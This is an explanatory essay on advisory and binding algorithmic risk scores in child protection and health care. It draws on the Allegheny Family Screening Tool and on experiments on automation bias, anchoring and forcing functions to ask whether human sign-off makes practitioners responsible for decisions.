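# Advisory and binding risk scores in social work and health care, and whether human sign-off restores responsibility

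## What makes a risk score advisory or binding?

A risk score is a number or category, computed from data about a person, that estimates the chance of a bad outcome or the level of need. Child protection agencies use risk scores to choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, hospitals to find patients who may be getting worse, and welfare services to decide how much help a person gets. A score is advisory if the practitioner may follow or reject it under the rules, and binding if it fixes the decision and the practitioner has no power to change it.

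Several arrangements fall between those two, and an agency can call most of them advisory. An invented case helps to tell them apart. A teacher rings a child protection hotline about a six-year-old boy who keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The hotline worker must either screen the referral in, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screen it out, which closes it. Software searches the agency's records on the boy and the adults he lives with, and returns a score of 17 out of 20.

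### Score, threshold and decision

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that ranks children by risk on a 20-point scale. The developers divided the predicted probabilities into twenty equal-sized groups and numbered them, so a score of 17 places a child above roughly four-fifths of the children in the comparison data. It does not mean an 85 per cent chance of harm, and if serious harm is rare, the child's own probability may still be low.

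A score of 17 has no consequences until somebody sets a threshold. The invented agency investigates cases that score 16 or higher. Its managers chose 16 based on how many investigators they employ and how many missed cases they were willing to accept. If they raise the threshold to 18, the boy falls below it, though neither he nor the model has changed. The threshold is therefore a policy, even when it is built into the software and looks like part of the calculation.

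The decision is the step that directly affects the family. Someone might object to the score because the records belong to another man with the father's name, or to the threshold because a cutoff of 16 sends investigators to too many harmless homes. They might also accept both and object only to the decision, for example because the boy's grandmother moved in last week and now feeds him, which no database shows.

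### Five arrangements for one referral

When the score serves only as information, the worker sees 17 next to her notes on the call, and no threshold applies. She can screen the boy in or out, and either choice requires only the note she would have written anyway. She can change the score only by getting a wrong record corrected.

**Recommendation.** The threshold now applies, and the word "investigate" appears beside the 17. The worker has the same powers as before, but using them is riskier for her. If she screens the boy out and he comes to harm, the file will show that she rejected a recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the false beliefs that agencies rely on when they put a person in charge of a system in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is that operators always have real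 authority to decide. Some operators leave an output alone because they fear what will happen to them if they override it and it later turns out to be right.

**Default.** An investigation opens unless someone acts to stop it. To screen the boy out, the worker must write down her reasons and get a supervisor's approval; Allegheny County requires such approval for its highest-risk group. This takes half an hour and may involve an awkward conversation, whereas accepting the score takes one click. Some defaults also have a time limit. The classic ten-level scale of automation, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces, includes a level at which the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Managers can make a default much harder to override by shortening that time or making the supervisor harder to reach, while still calling the score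 "advisory".

When a score is **binding with no override**, a score of 17 against a threshold of 16 opens an investigation that neither the worker nor her supervisor can stop. Managers can change the threshold, but only for every family at once. The worker keeps whatever influence she has over the inputs, such as how she codes the teacher's account. Australia put its aged care assessors in this position in November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

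On the day of the call, a **binding score with later review** works the same way as one without review. Afterwards, though, the family can ask another body to look at the decision. Most of the burden then falls on the family, who must learn that the right exists, apply, and wait, usually while the decision stands. The outcomes open to them depend on the reviewer's powers. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 (Australian Government, 2026) allows the tribunal to affirm a decision, vary it, or set it aside and either substitute its own or send the matter back to the original decision-maker. A new decision normally takes effect from the date of the old one, which works well when an agency has wrongly refused a payment but helps much less when an investigator has already searched a family's home.

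Engineers have used scales of this kind since the 1970s. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) calls them extremely influential but contentious, in part because they leave out how the person and the machine actually work together. The five arrangements have the same weakness, since they specify who is allowed to act, but practitioners often don't act even when they are allowed to.

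### Formal status and effective authority

A score's formal status is its place in the rules, while its effective authority is its power to change a decision in practice. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew this distinction for firms in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and asked when a boss with that right loses control.

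"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a boss who learns enough to choose a project herself with probability *E*, and a subordinate who learns enough to propose one with probability *e*. If she is informed, she decides. If only he is informed, which happens in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, she approves his proposal, so he has real authority without formal authority. A scoring tool can take the subordinate's place. Because it nearly always produces an answer, *e* is close to 1, and the score effectively determines the outcome in about 1 − *E* of cases. A hotline worker who has time to study 30 of every 100 files formally decides all 100, but the score determines the outcome in about 70.

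The fit is loose, since Aghion and Tirole wrote about employees with their own interests, and software has none. Still, the model gives agencies that blame careless staff a reason to doubt that explanation. An uninformed boss who approves the proposal is acting sensibly, because her own pick might well be worse. Telling her to be more critical will not help much if she lacks the time to inform herself.

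Poland's employment service shows how much practice can differ from the rules. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of support. The rules allowed advisors to override the result. But according to the EDPS, advisors had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

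A worker under a binding score can also have more say in practice than the rules grant her, if she enters the answers herself and has learnt which ones push the total past 16.

### Signing, overriding, deferring and sending back

Sign-off is a named person's recorded act of making or approving the decision. An agency can collect a signature under any of the five arrangements, including the binding ones. The signature looks the same whether the signer considered the case carefully or had no power to change the decision.

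An override is a practitioner's decision that departs from the recommendation attached to a risk score. If she sees only a score of 17, with no recommendation, she strictly has nothing to override. If she gets a wrong record corrected and then follows the new score, that is not an override either.

Automation deference means following a system's output without enough checking. Psychologists call the resulting errors automation bias, and De-Arteaga and colleagues divide them into two types. A commission error is acting on a mistaken output, as when a worker sends an investigator because of a score of 17 although a teacher's account makes clear that the records concern another family. An omission error is failing to act because no warning appeared, as when a worker drops a referral with a score of 3 although the caller described bruises. Following a score is not deference if the worker has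 read the file, thought it through and agrees.

Remittal means sending a decision back to be made again. In review, a tribunal sets aside the agency's decision and returns it to the agency with any orders or recommendations. In system design, the software returns a case to the practitioner. Computer scientists call this "learning to defer", meaning that the machine defers to the person. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a model that passes a case to an expert when its own prediction looks unreliable. Developers can leave the existing model unchanged and train only the rule for passing cases on. For the boy, the screen would show no score, perhaps because two databases disagree about who lives with him, and the worker would decide unaided. Agencies should not assume that their tools do this. The EDPS warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty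 may carry on if it has no explicit mechanism for handing over the case.

### Why 90 per cent agreement does not prove deference

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the score, is the easiest figure for an agency to produce. A high rate does not support critics who take it as proof that staff rubber-stamp the score, or defenders who might take it as proof that the tool is good.

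Suppose two hotline workers, Ruth and Daniel, each handle 100 referrals and end up agreeing with the score in 90. Without the score, Ruth would have reached the same answer as the score in 88 cases and Daniel in 60. Assume that neither ever changes an answer that already matches the score. This is close to the finding in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) that participants whose first answer matched the AI's almost never changed it.

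| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed unaided | 88 | 60 |
| Disagreed at first | 12 | 40 |
| Moved to the score's answer | 2 | 30 |
| Kept own answer | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Switch rate | 17% | 75% |

The last row is the share of initial disagreements in which the worker switches to the score's answer, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. The score changed Ruth's decision in 2 of 12 disagreements and Daniel's in 30 of 40.

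Real data show the same thing, though less neatly. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment with advice from several AI systems at once. On one task, the average agreement rate was 90 per cent and the switch rate was 74 per cent. On another, agreement was 85 per cent, but the switch rate was only 38 per cent.

There is no agreed norm for how much acceptance is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists some candidates, including a rule that reliance is excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the system is right. If the score is right 80 times in 100, Ruth's 90 per cent acceptance rate counts as excessive under that rule, even though she would have agreed with the score 88 times without seeing it. She and the tool may make the same mistakes.

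A better test is to record the practitioner's judgment before and after she sees the score. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a design of this kind. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay participants, so their results may not carry over to social workers. Where staff cannot record a first judgment in every case, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes instead comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not.

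Even the switch rate is not enough to tell whether Daniel defers to the score, because he may have been right to change his mind. The choice is between screening in and screening out, so either Daniel or the score is right in each disagreement. Suppose he switched in 30 of his 40 disagreements, a rate of 75 per cent, and the score was right in 24 of the 40. If he switched in 22 of those 24 and in 8 of the 16 where he was right, he could to some extent tell good advice from bad, because he switched more often when the score was right. If he switched in 18 of the 24 and in 12 of the 16, he switched three times in four whether the score was right or wrong, which looks like deference.

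This is why it matters what workers do when the score is wrong. Experimenters can plant errors, but agencies can't decently do that with real children. In Allegheny County, however, a software fault fed wrong inputs into some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers there screened in 66 per cent of all the cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those that it flagged by mistake. So the workers were using something besides the score. The gap is modest, though many of the errors were small. "Mistake" here means only that correct inputs would have given a score below the threshold for mandatory investigation. It doesn't mean that the child was safe, and the agency may never find out whether children in the families it doesn't investigate are in danger.

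### What the signature is supposed to prove

When an agency responds to criticism of a risk score by pointing out that a practitioner signs every decision, its defense depends on the answers to three questions.

Practitioners might treat an advisory score just as they would a binding one. Only evidence like the before-and-after comparison can show whether a score's formal status changes what they do.

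Even if their behaviour does change, outcomes may not improve. Ruth kept her own answer ten times when the score disagreed. That helped the children only if she was right more often than the score in those cases. The EDPS says more generally that adding a human to the process does not in itself ensure better results.

Good outcomes would not settle whether signing a decision makes a worker responsible for it, since she may sign a hundred sound decisions that she had no power to change. The law also does not always attribute a decision to the person who made it. Under the Australian Government statute, when the tribunal replaces an agency's decision with its own, the new decision counts for most purposes as the agency's.

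## Does an advisory label or a required decision reduce deference?

Agencies that call a score advisory and ask a practitioner to decide imply that these measures make the practitioner less likely to defer to the score. Controlled experiments can test this claim. Experimenters give people advice that is sometimes wrong, vary one feature of how they present it, and count how often people follow it.

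### Why people follow wrong advice

People defer partly because they check the other evidence less when they have an automated aid. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students do a simplified flying task in which they tracked a moving target, followed a map and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. She told this half that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

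The monitor gave no alert at six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. At six other events, the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, while nearly a quarter followed all six.

On average, the students guessed that the monitor's instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. At the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the monitor responded correctly to 83, against 72 for those without it. They still did better over all 100 events, including the 12 where it did not work properly. Anyone who wants to reduce deference has to weigh the errors this would avoid against the correct responses it might lose.

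Inattention can't fully explain deference, because people also follow wrong advice when the contrary evidence is in front of them. Psychologists call a first answer that pulls later judgments towards it an anchor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this could happen because a proposed diagnosis leads physicians to look for features that fit it.

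Training physicians about AI does not eliminate deference to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

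If both groups scored the same on the three sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. The physicians didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice and had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

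People also sometimes reject advice that they would have done better to follow, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as "algorithm aversion". *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. A measure that makes practitioners more sceptical of all advice may therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

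### Changing the wording

An agency can call a risk score advisory whether it shows a hotline worker only the number 17 or adds the word "investigate". Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested a similar contrast in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians in the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

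One group of respondents decided without advice, and the other four saw advice from a language model. For two of those four, the researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to bias the model so that it suggested the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The advice also came in two styles. Prescriptive advice recommended calling for police or medical help, while descriptive advice either flagged the call for risk of violence or showed no flag.

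Respondents without advice were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased model gave prescriptive advice, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary left out. If clinicians called the police on 30 of 100 white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40 of 100 African-American men in the same situations. The odds ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience gave little protection. With descriptive flags from the same biased model, neither group showed a detectable disparity.

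The flags seem to have worked by reducing the model's influence. A prescriptive recommendation from the biased model to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82. A flag from that model multiplied them by 0.87, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. On the same invented baseline of 30 in 100, the recommendation would raise police calls to about 55, and the flag would leave them near 30.

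That difference in influence is large and well supported. The evidence that flags remove the racial disparity is weaker because the margins of error overlap. Among clinicians, the odds ratio for African-American men could plausibly be from 1.06 to 2.25 with prescriptive advice and from 0.76 to 1.65 with flags. The experiment also changed more than the wording, because the descriptive version showed nothing where the prescriptive version recommended medical help. Respondents who got flags therefore saw advice on fewer calls.

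Weaker influence is a drawback when the advice is good. Clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 2.74 when the unbiased model recommended it, but only 1.57 when it raised a flag. Still, they followed the unbiased flags to some extent and ignored the biased ones, which is roughly the desired result. Adam and colleagues aren't sure why this happened, but they suggest that the biased model called for police help so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. The experiment measured whether clinicians chose police or medical help, not whether they chose correctly, so it can't show how much good advice they disregarded.

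*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, argues that even purely descriptive systems are biased towards certain goals and values. Somebody decided, for example, to flag the risk that the man becomes violent and not the risk that the police hurt him.

Respondents could reject the advice in either style, so its formal status was the same. Two agencies with identical rules could get very different amounts of deference because only one shows the word "investigate" on the screen.

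Changing the adviser's label had much less effect. Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were about as accurate under either label. Both the radiologists and the other physicians did much worse when the advice was wrong. About 28 per cent of radiologists and 42 per cent of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice.

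Given that gap between opinion and behaviour, an agency can't safely conclude that its staff don't defer to the tool just because they say in a survey that they are sceptical of it.

None of these experiments varied only whether the advice was called "advisory" or "indicative", so we have to infer the effect of the label. Such a label tells a practitioner that the score may be wrong and that she needn't follow it. The closest equivalent is Skitka's instructions to her students, who knew that the monitor could be wrong and which instruments to trust instead. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Skitka had no group that used the monitor without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little, but it plainly didn't help enough.

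Practitioners might also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits their existing beliefs about a group of people and rejecting it when it doesn't. This is called selective adherence, and it would undermine the idea that human judgment filters out a tool's bias. For example, an official who distrusts a group would follow harsh advice about its members and overrule lenient advice.

The experiment by Adam and colleagues indirectly tests whether people follow a recommendation to call the police more readily when it concerns African-American or Muslim men. Their unbiased model recommended calling the police equally often for every group of men, so respondents who did this would have called the police on those men more often. With prescriptive advice from that model, clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police were 0.72 for African-American men and 0.98 for Muslim men, neither statistically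 different from 1. But the summaries stated the man's race outright, and Adam and colleagues concede that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have brought out more bias. Officials who decide about benefits or families may also behave differently.

### Deciding before seeing the score

If the score works as an anchor, one remedy is to hide it until the practitioner has recorded her own view. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight entered provisional diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise them.

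The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI on 91 per cent of findings when they saw its output at once and on 89 per cent when they made their own judgement first. Most dogs have few of the 33 findings, so most of the matches were easy, which makes the gap look smaller. Where the AI flagged a finding as present, the radiologists who saw its output at once agreed in 71 per cent of cases, and those who judged first agreed in 65 per cent.

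The results near the AI's flagging threshold are more telling. The AI red-flagged any finding for which its confidence reached 60 per cent. Among radiologists who saw the output at once, the share who reported a finding rose from 20 per cent just below the threshold to 48 per cent just above it. Among those who judged before seeing the output, it rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Some rise is to be expected, because findings above the threshold may have been easier to see. But the larger rise in the first group suggests that the flag itself influenced the radiologists, since the AI was hardly more confident just above the threshold than just below it.

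Radiologists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output rarely changed it afterwards, doing so in 70 of 10,560 cases. The output contradicted their first answer in well over a thousand cases, and they switched in about 5 per cent of those. Their final diagnoses agreed with the AI 89 per cent of the time, almost entirely because their first answers already matched its output.

They probably should have followed the AI's advice more often, since it was right on 94 per cent of findings and the two groups of radiologists on 91 and 90 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues think the effort of reopening a finished analysis partly explains why they didn't. A radiologist who has already reached a diagnosis has to stop, reassess and reaffirm it, and many gave the AI's output only a brief look.

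Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists, who averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. But those who judged first felt that the AI did less to speed them up, and they called it useful for 17 per cent of images, against 36 per cent in the other group. They were also less likely to say they would consult a colleague when they had marked a finding the AI had not flagged (6 per cent, against 11). With 19 participants, several of these differences could be due to chance.

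The order of judgment hardly mattered for critical findings, which need immediate care. When the AI flagged one, 67 per cent of the radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed, as did 65 per cent of those who made their own judgment first. Perhaps they looked more carefully when a mistake could be fatal. If social workers do the same, anchoring would cause most of its harm in routine cases.

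### Making people stop and think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) start from the idea that people act on a general impression of the AI's competence and rarely weigh each recommendation separately. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts this habit at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses some of these functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

The 199 participants, recruited online and without special expertise, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. In one set of conditions, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In another, participants had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make a decision before seeing it and then update that decision.

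In cases where the AI was wrong, 49 per cent of people working without it picked the right ingredient, compared with 8 per cent of those given immediate advice and an explanation. Unlike the trial in Pakistan, this experiment had an unaided group, so the drop is clear evidence that wrong advice can leave people much worse off than no advice. The forcing devices raised the figure to 27 per cent, recovering a little under half of the drop. The three devices did not differ significantly from one another.

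Over all the meals, however, forcing made almost no difference, with 57 per cent of choices right with it and 56 per cent without. Since people did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that about 67 per cent of choices in those cases were right with forcing and 72 per cent without it, because people rejected more of the good advice.

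| | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologists who judged first | 94% | 66% |
| Lay people with immediate, explained advice | about 72% | 8% |
| Lay people with a forcing device | about 67% | 27% |

The radiologists' figures cover only the findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the correct answer is most certain.

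Either device raises overall accuracy only if the advice is wrong often enough. Judging first raised the radiologists' accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. If *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, judging first helps only when 4*e* is greater than 2(1 − *e*), so *e* must exceed one-third. For the forcing devices, the gain was 19 points and the loss about 5, so the break-even point is about 21 per cent. These figures are rough, and the radiologists' differences are within the margin of error. The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight. An agency that thinks a needless investigation is much worse than a missed one, or the reverse, would have to weight the two mistakes differently.

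People disliked the designs that forced them to think and rated them as more complex. The more people liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. The wait also takes time away from other work. A 30-second wait on each of 40 referrals takes 20 minutes out of a working day.

The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues separated people who enjoy effortful thinking from people who don't. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing raised the first group's success rate from 2 to 11 per cent when the advice was wrong. The second group's rate went from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Both groups gained about equally at spotting the right ingredient to remove.

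### Making people answer for the decision

Sign-off is supposed to work through accountability, since a worker who may have to defend a decision she signed should check more carefully. Some experiments support this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but that difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

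Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights with opportunities for automation errors. In a later analysis, pilots who felt accountable for their performance tended to do better. But that feeling was not randomly assigned, and pilots who have it may be more careful anyway.

The results may differ because students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so accountability is new to them, whereas pilots already answer for their work. Social workers and doctors are more like the pilots, so if this explanation is right, a signature may add little to the responsibility they already feel.

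Deference also depends on which decisions workers have to justify. If only overrides need written reasons, a worker can follow the score without explaining why. Fogliato and colleagues suggest a similar rule for radiologists, who might have to give written reasons for contradicting a confident AI on a critical finding, but they didn't test it. The rule might make radiologists engage with the advice, but it would also make rejecting it more work. To encourage checking, an agency would have to ask for reasons in at least some of the cases where the worker agrees with the score, and pay for the time that takes.

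### Explaining the score

An explanation is meant to show the practitioner when a score rests on bad evidence, and in the experiment with meals it did. The simulated AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and the screen showed the list of recognised ingredients beside the photograph. Participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the two, but few did. Adding a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference.

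Buçinca and colleagues point to earlier research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without evaluating its content. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no participant saw the same advice without an explanation, but it does show that an explanation is a poor safeguard by itself. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit, but from advice that was correct. Adam and colleagues warn that existing explanation methods may make mistakes harder to spot.

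Telling people how far to trust each piece of advice looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was based on the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

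An "advisory" label is the same for every case, so it gives the practitioner no reason to doubt one score more than another. The traffic light does give such a reason, but it also adds new evidence from three other models, and physicians may have deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for another model to detect. If an agency built a second child protection model from the same records, the second model would probably repeat the first one's mistakes, and the light would be green when both were wrong.

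### From vignettes to daily work

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* points out that most randomised trials of language models with physicians have used written cases, not consultations in which the physician is still gathering information. Physicians can't gather more evidence about a written case, but a hotline worker can ring a teacher back or ask who else lives with the child. She may then discover that the score is wrong, unless she has already stopped asking questions because of it.

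It's unclear whether laboratory experiments overstate or understate deference, and none of those described here used social workers. Careless answers to a web survey harm nobody, and Fogliato and colleagues accept that some radiologists may pay more attention at work. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. Social workers face plenty of both, and their managers may want them to follow the score. Hotline workers in Allegheny County did reject many miscalculated scores, so the most alarming laboratory figures can't be assumed to apply to child protection.

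The veterinary radiologists' views of the AI also changed as they used it. The two groups' views of its usefulness differed by less than 10 percentage points over the first five images and by as much as 30 over the last five. Those who had to judge first seem to have lost patience with the tool within two sessions. If a hotline imposed the same rule for years, its staff might enter a hasty first answer just to unlock the score.

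The error rates are also artificial. ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half of the cases that some physicians saw in Pakistan and in half of the cases in the 2026 trial, while the advice on chest X-rays was wrong in a quarter. The veterinary AI, a real tool that the company was considering deploying, was wrong on only 6 per cent of findings, far below the one-third error rate at which judging first would have started to raise the radiologists' accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues could calculate this rate because at least ten radiologists had already labelled every image. A child protection agency has no such panel, so it may not know whether its score is wrong often enough for a forced pause to do more good than harm.

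## How do child protection workers use scores they may reject?

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The county has let several research teams study its records, which provide rare evidence of what practitioners do with an advisory score over years of work with real families.

### The hotline decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, and the score plays no part in those cases. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, which are mostly of neglect. These made up 85 per cent of referrals in the data that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) analysed for *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. A report about the invented boy who comes to school hungry would be one of them.

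The worker takes the call, looks up the family's history in the county's records, and enters the allegations and the people involved. She then runs the tool. She can recommend an investigation, a visit to find out whether an investigation is warranted, or no action. A supervisor reviews every recommendation. The whole process takes 25 to 35 minutes on average (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). Because the worker sees the score only after looking up the family's history, she has a chance to form her own view first, but unlike some of the veterinary radiologists, she doesn't have to record it.

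If the county screens the referral in, an investigator visits the home, speaks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. The investigator never sees the score, so researchers can compare hotline decisions with later events that the score has not directly influenced. But the hotline worker rarely learns what happened to the family, so she can't learn from experience when the score tends to be wrong.

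### What the number predicts

The current model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It therefore predicts what investigators and courts will do, and only indirectly what parents will do. If the authorities have removed children from some kinds of families too readily, the model may give those families high scores. The developers left out race but included records of earlier referrals and involvement with the courts and the jail.

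The first version also had a second model, which estimated the chance of another referral within two years if the county took no action. The screen showed the highest result from either model for any child in the household. In an example from *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a methodology report by Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, the older of two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The worker sees 15 and cannot tell from that number alone which child or event it concerns.

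The department later dropped the re-referral model because people may call repeatedly about a family for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. Workers still see one score for the whole household.

### Default at the top, advice in the middle

In April 2024, Allegheny County DHS described these rules in a review of research on the tool:

| Score | Ages of children | What the worker sees | Default |
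|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Screen out |
| Any other combination | | The number | None |

The high-risk protocol is harder to depart from than the low-risk one, although the two look symmetrical on the screen. Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that a worker needs a supervisor's explicit approval to screen out a high-risk referral, but not to screen in a low-risk one. The low-risk protocol is therefore closer to a recommendation. In the middle range, where no protocol applies, the score is only information. The tool thus combines three of the five arrangements.

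This asymmetry protects more against missing a child in danger than against investigating a family needlessly. A county more worried about needless investigations could reverse it without changing the model.

The county introduced the low-risk protocol in November 2018 for families with a score below 10 and no child under 12, and extended it to the present group in October 2019. The high-risk group was originally called "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could always override it.

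Allegheny County DHS still uses the tool, according to its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The department describes the tool there as "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment." The page does not mention the protocols, under which some scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to stop it, or the thresholds for those scores.

### How far the default moves decisions

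De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions in the 19 months before the county introduced the tool with those in the 17 months after. They calculated the scores that the earlier referrals would have received. Workers investigated 58 per cent of referrals in the high-risk group before the launch and 71 per cent afterwards. The rise began in the month of the launch.

Without the tool, workers would have screened out 42 of every 100 such referrals. If nothing else changed and they still opened every investigation they would have opened anyway, the tool changed the decision in 13 of those 42, or about 31 per cent. This switch rate is much lower than the agreement rate of 71 per cent might suggest, but it may understate the tool's effect because a software fault kept the "mandatory" label off some of these referrals.

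Cheng and Chouldechova report that the county investigated 63 per cent of 1,494 referrals that did carry the label between December 2016 and July 2018. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar rate, 66 per cent. An earlier study that Allegheny County DHS cites found that supervisors overrode the label in about a quarter of cases. The studies cover different periods and exclude different cases, but overrides were routine in all three, even though the county called the investigations mandatory.

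The tool changed which families the county investigated much more than how many. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county continued to screen in about 45 per cent of all discretionary referrals, probably because it investigates as many cases as it has staff for. It investigated more of the highest-scoring families and fewer with low and moderate scores.

Outside the high-risk group, the score has much less influence. Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals with similar allegations, family members and sources, and allowed for differences between supervisors and months. For the most experienced workers, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, so a five-point gap between otherwise similar families corresponds to a difference of only four percentage points. This may understate the score's influence, because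 the comparison already accounts for some of the facts used to calculate the score.

Within the mandatory group, the score had no detectable association with the decision after the same adjustments. Workers and supervisors apparently responded to the "mandatory" label, and a score of 20 influenced them little more than an 18.

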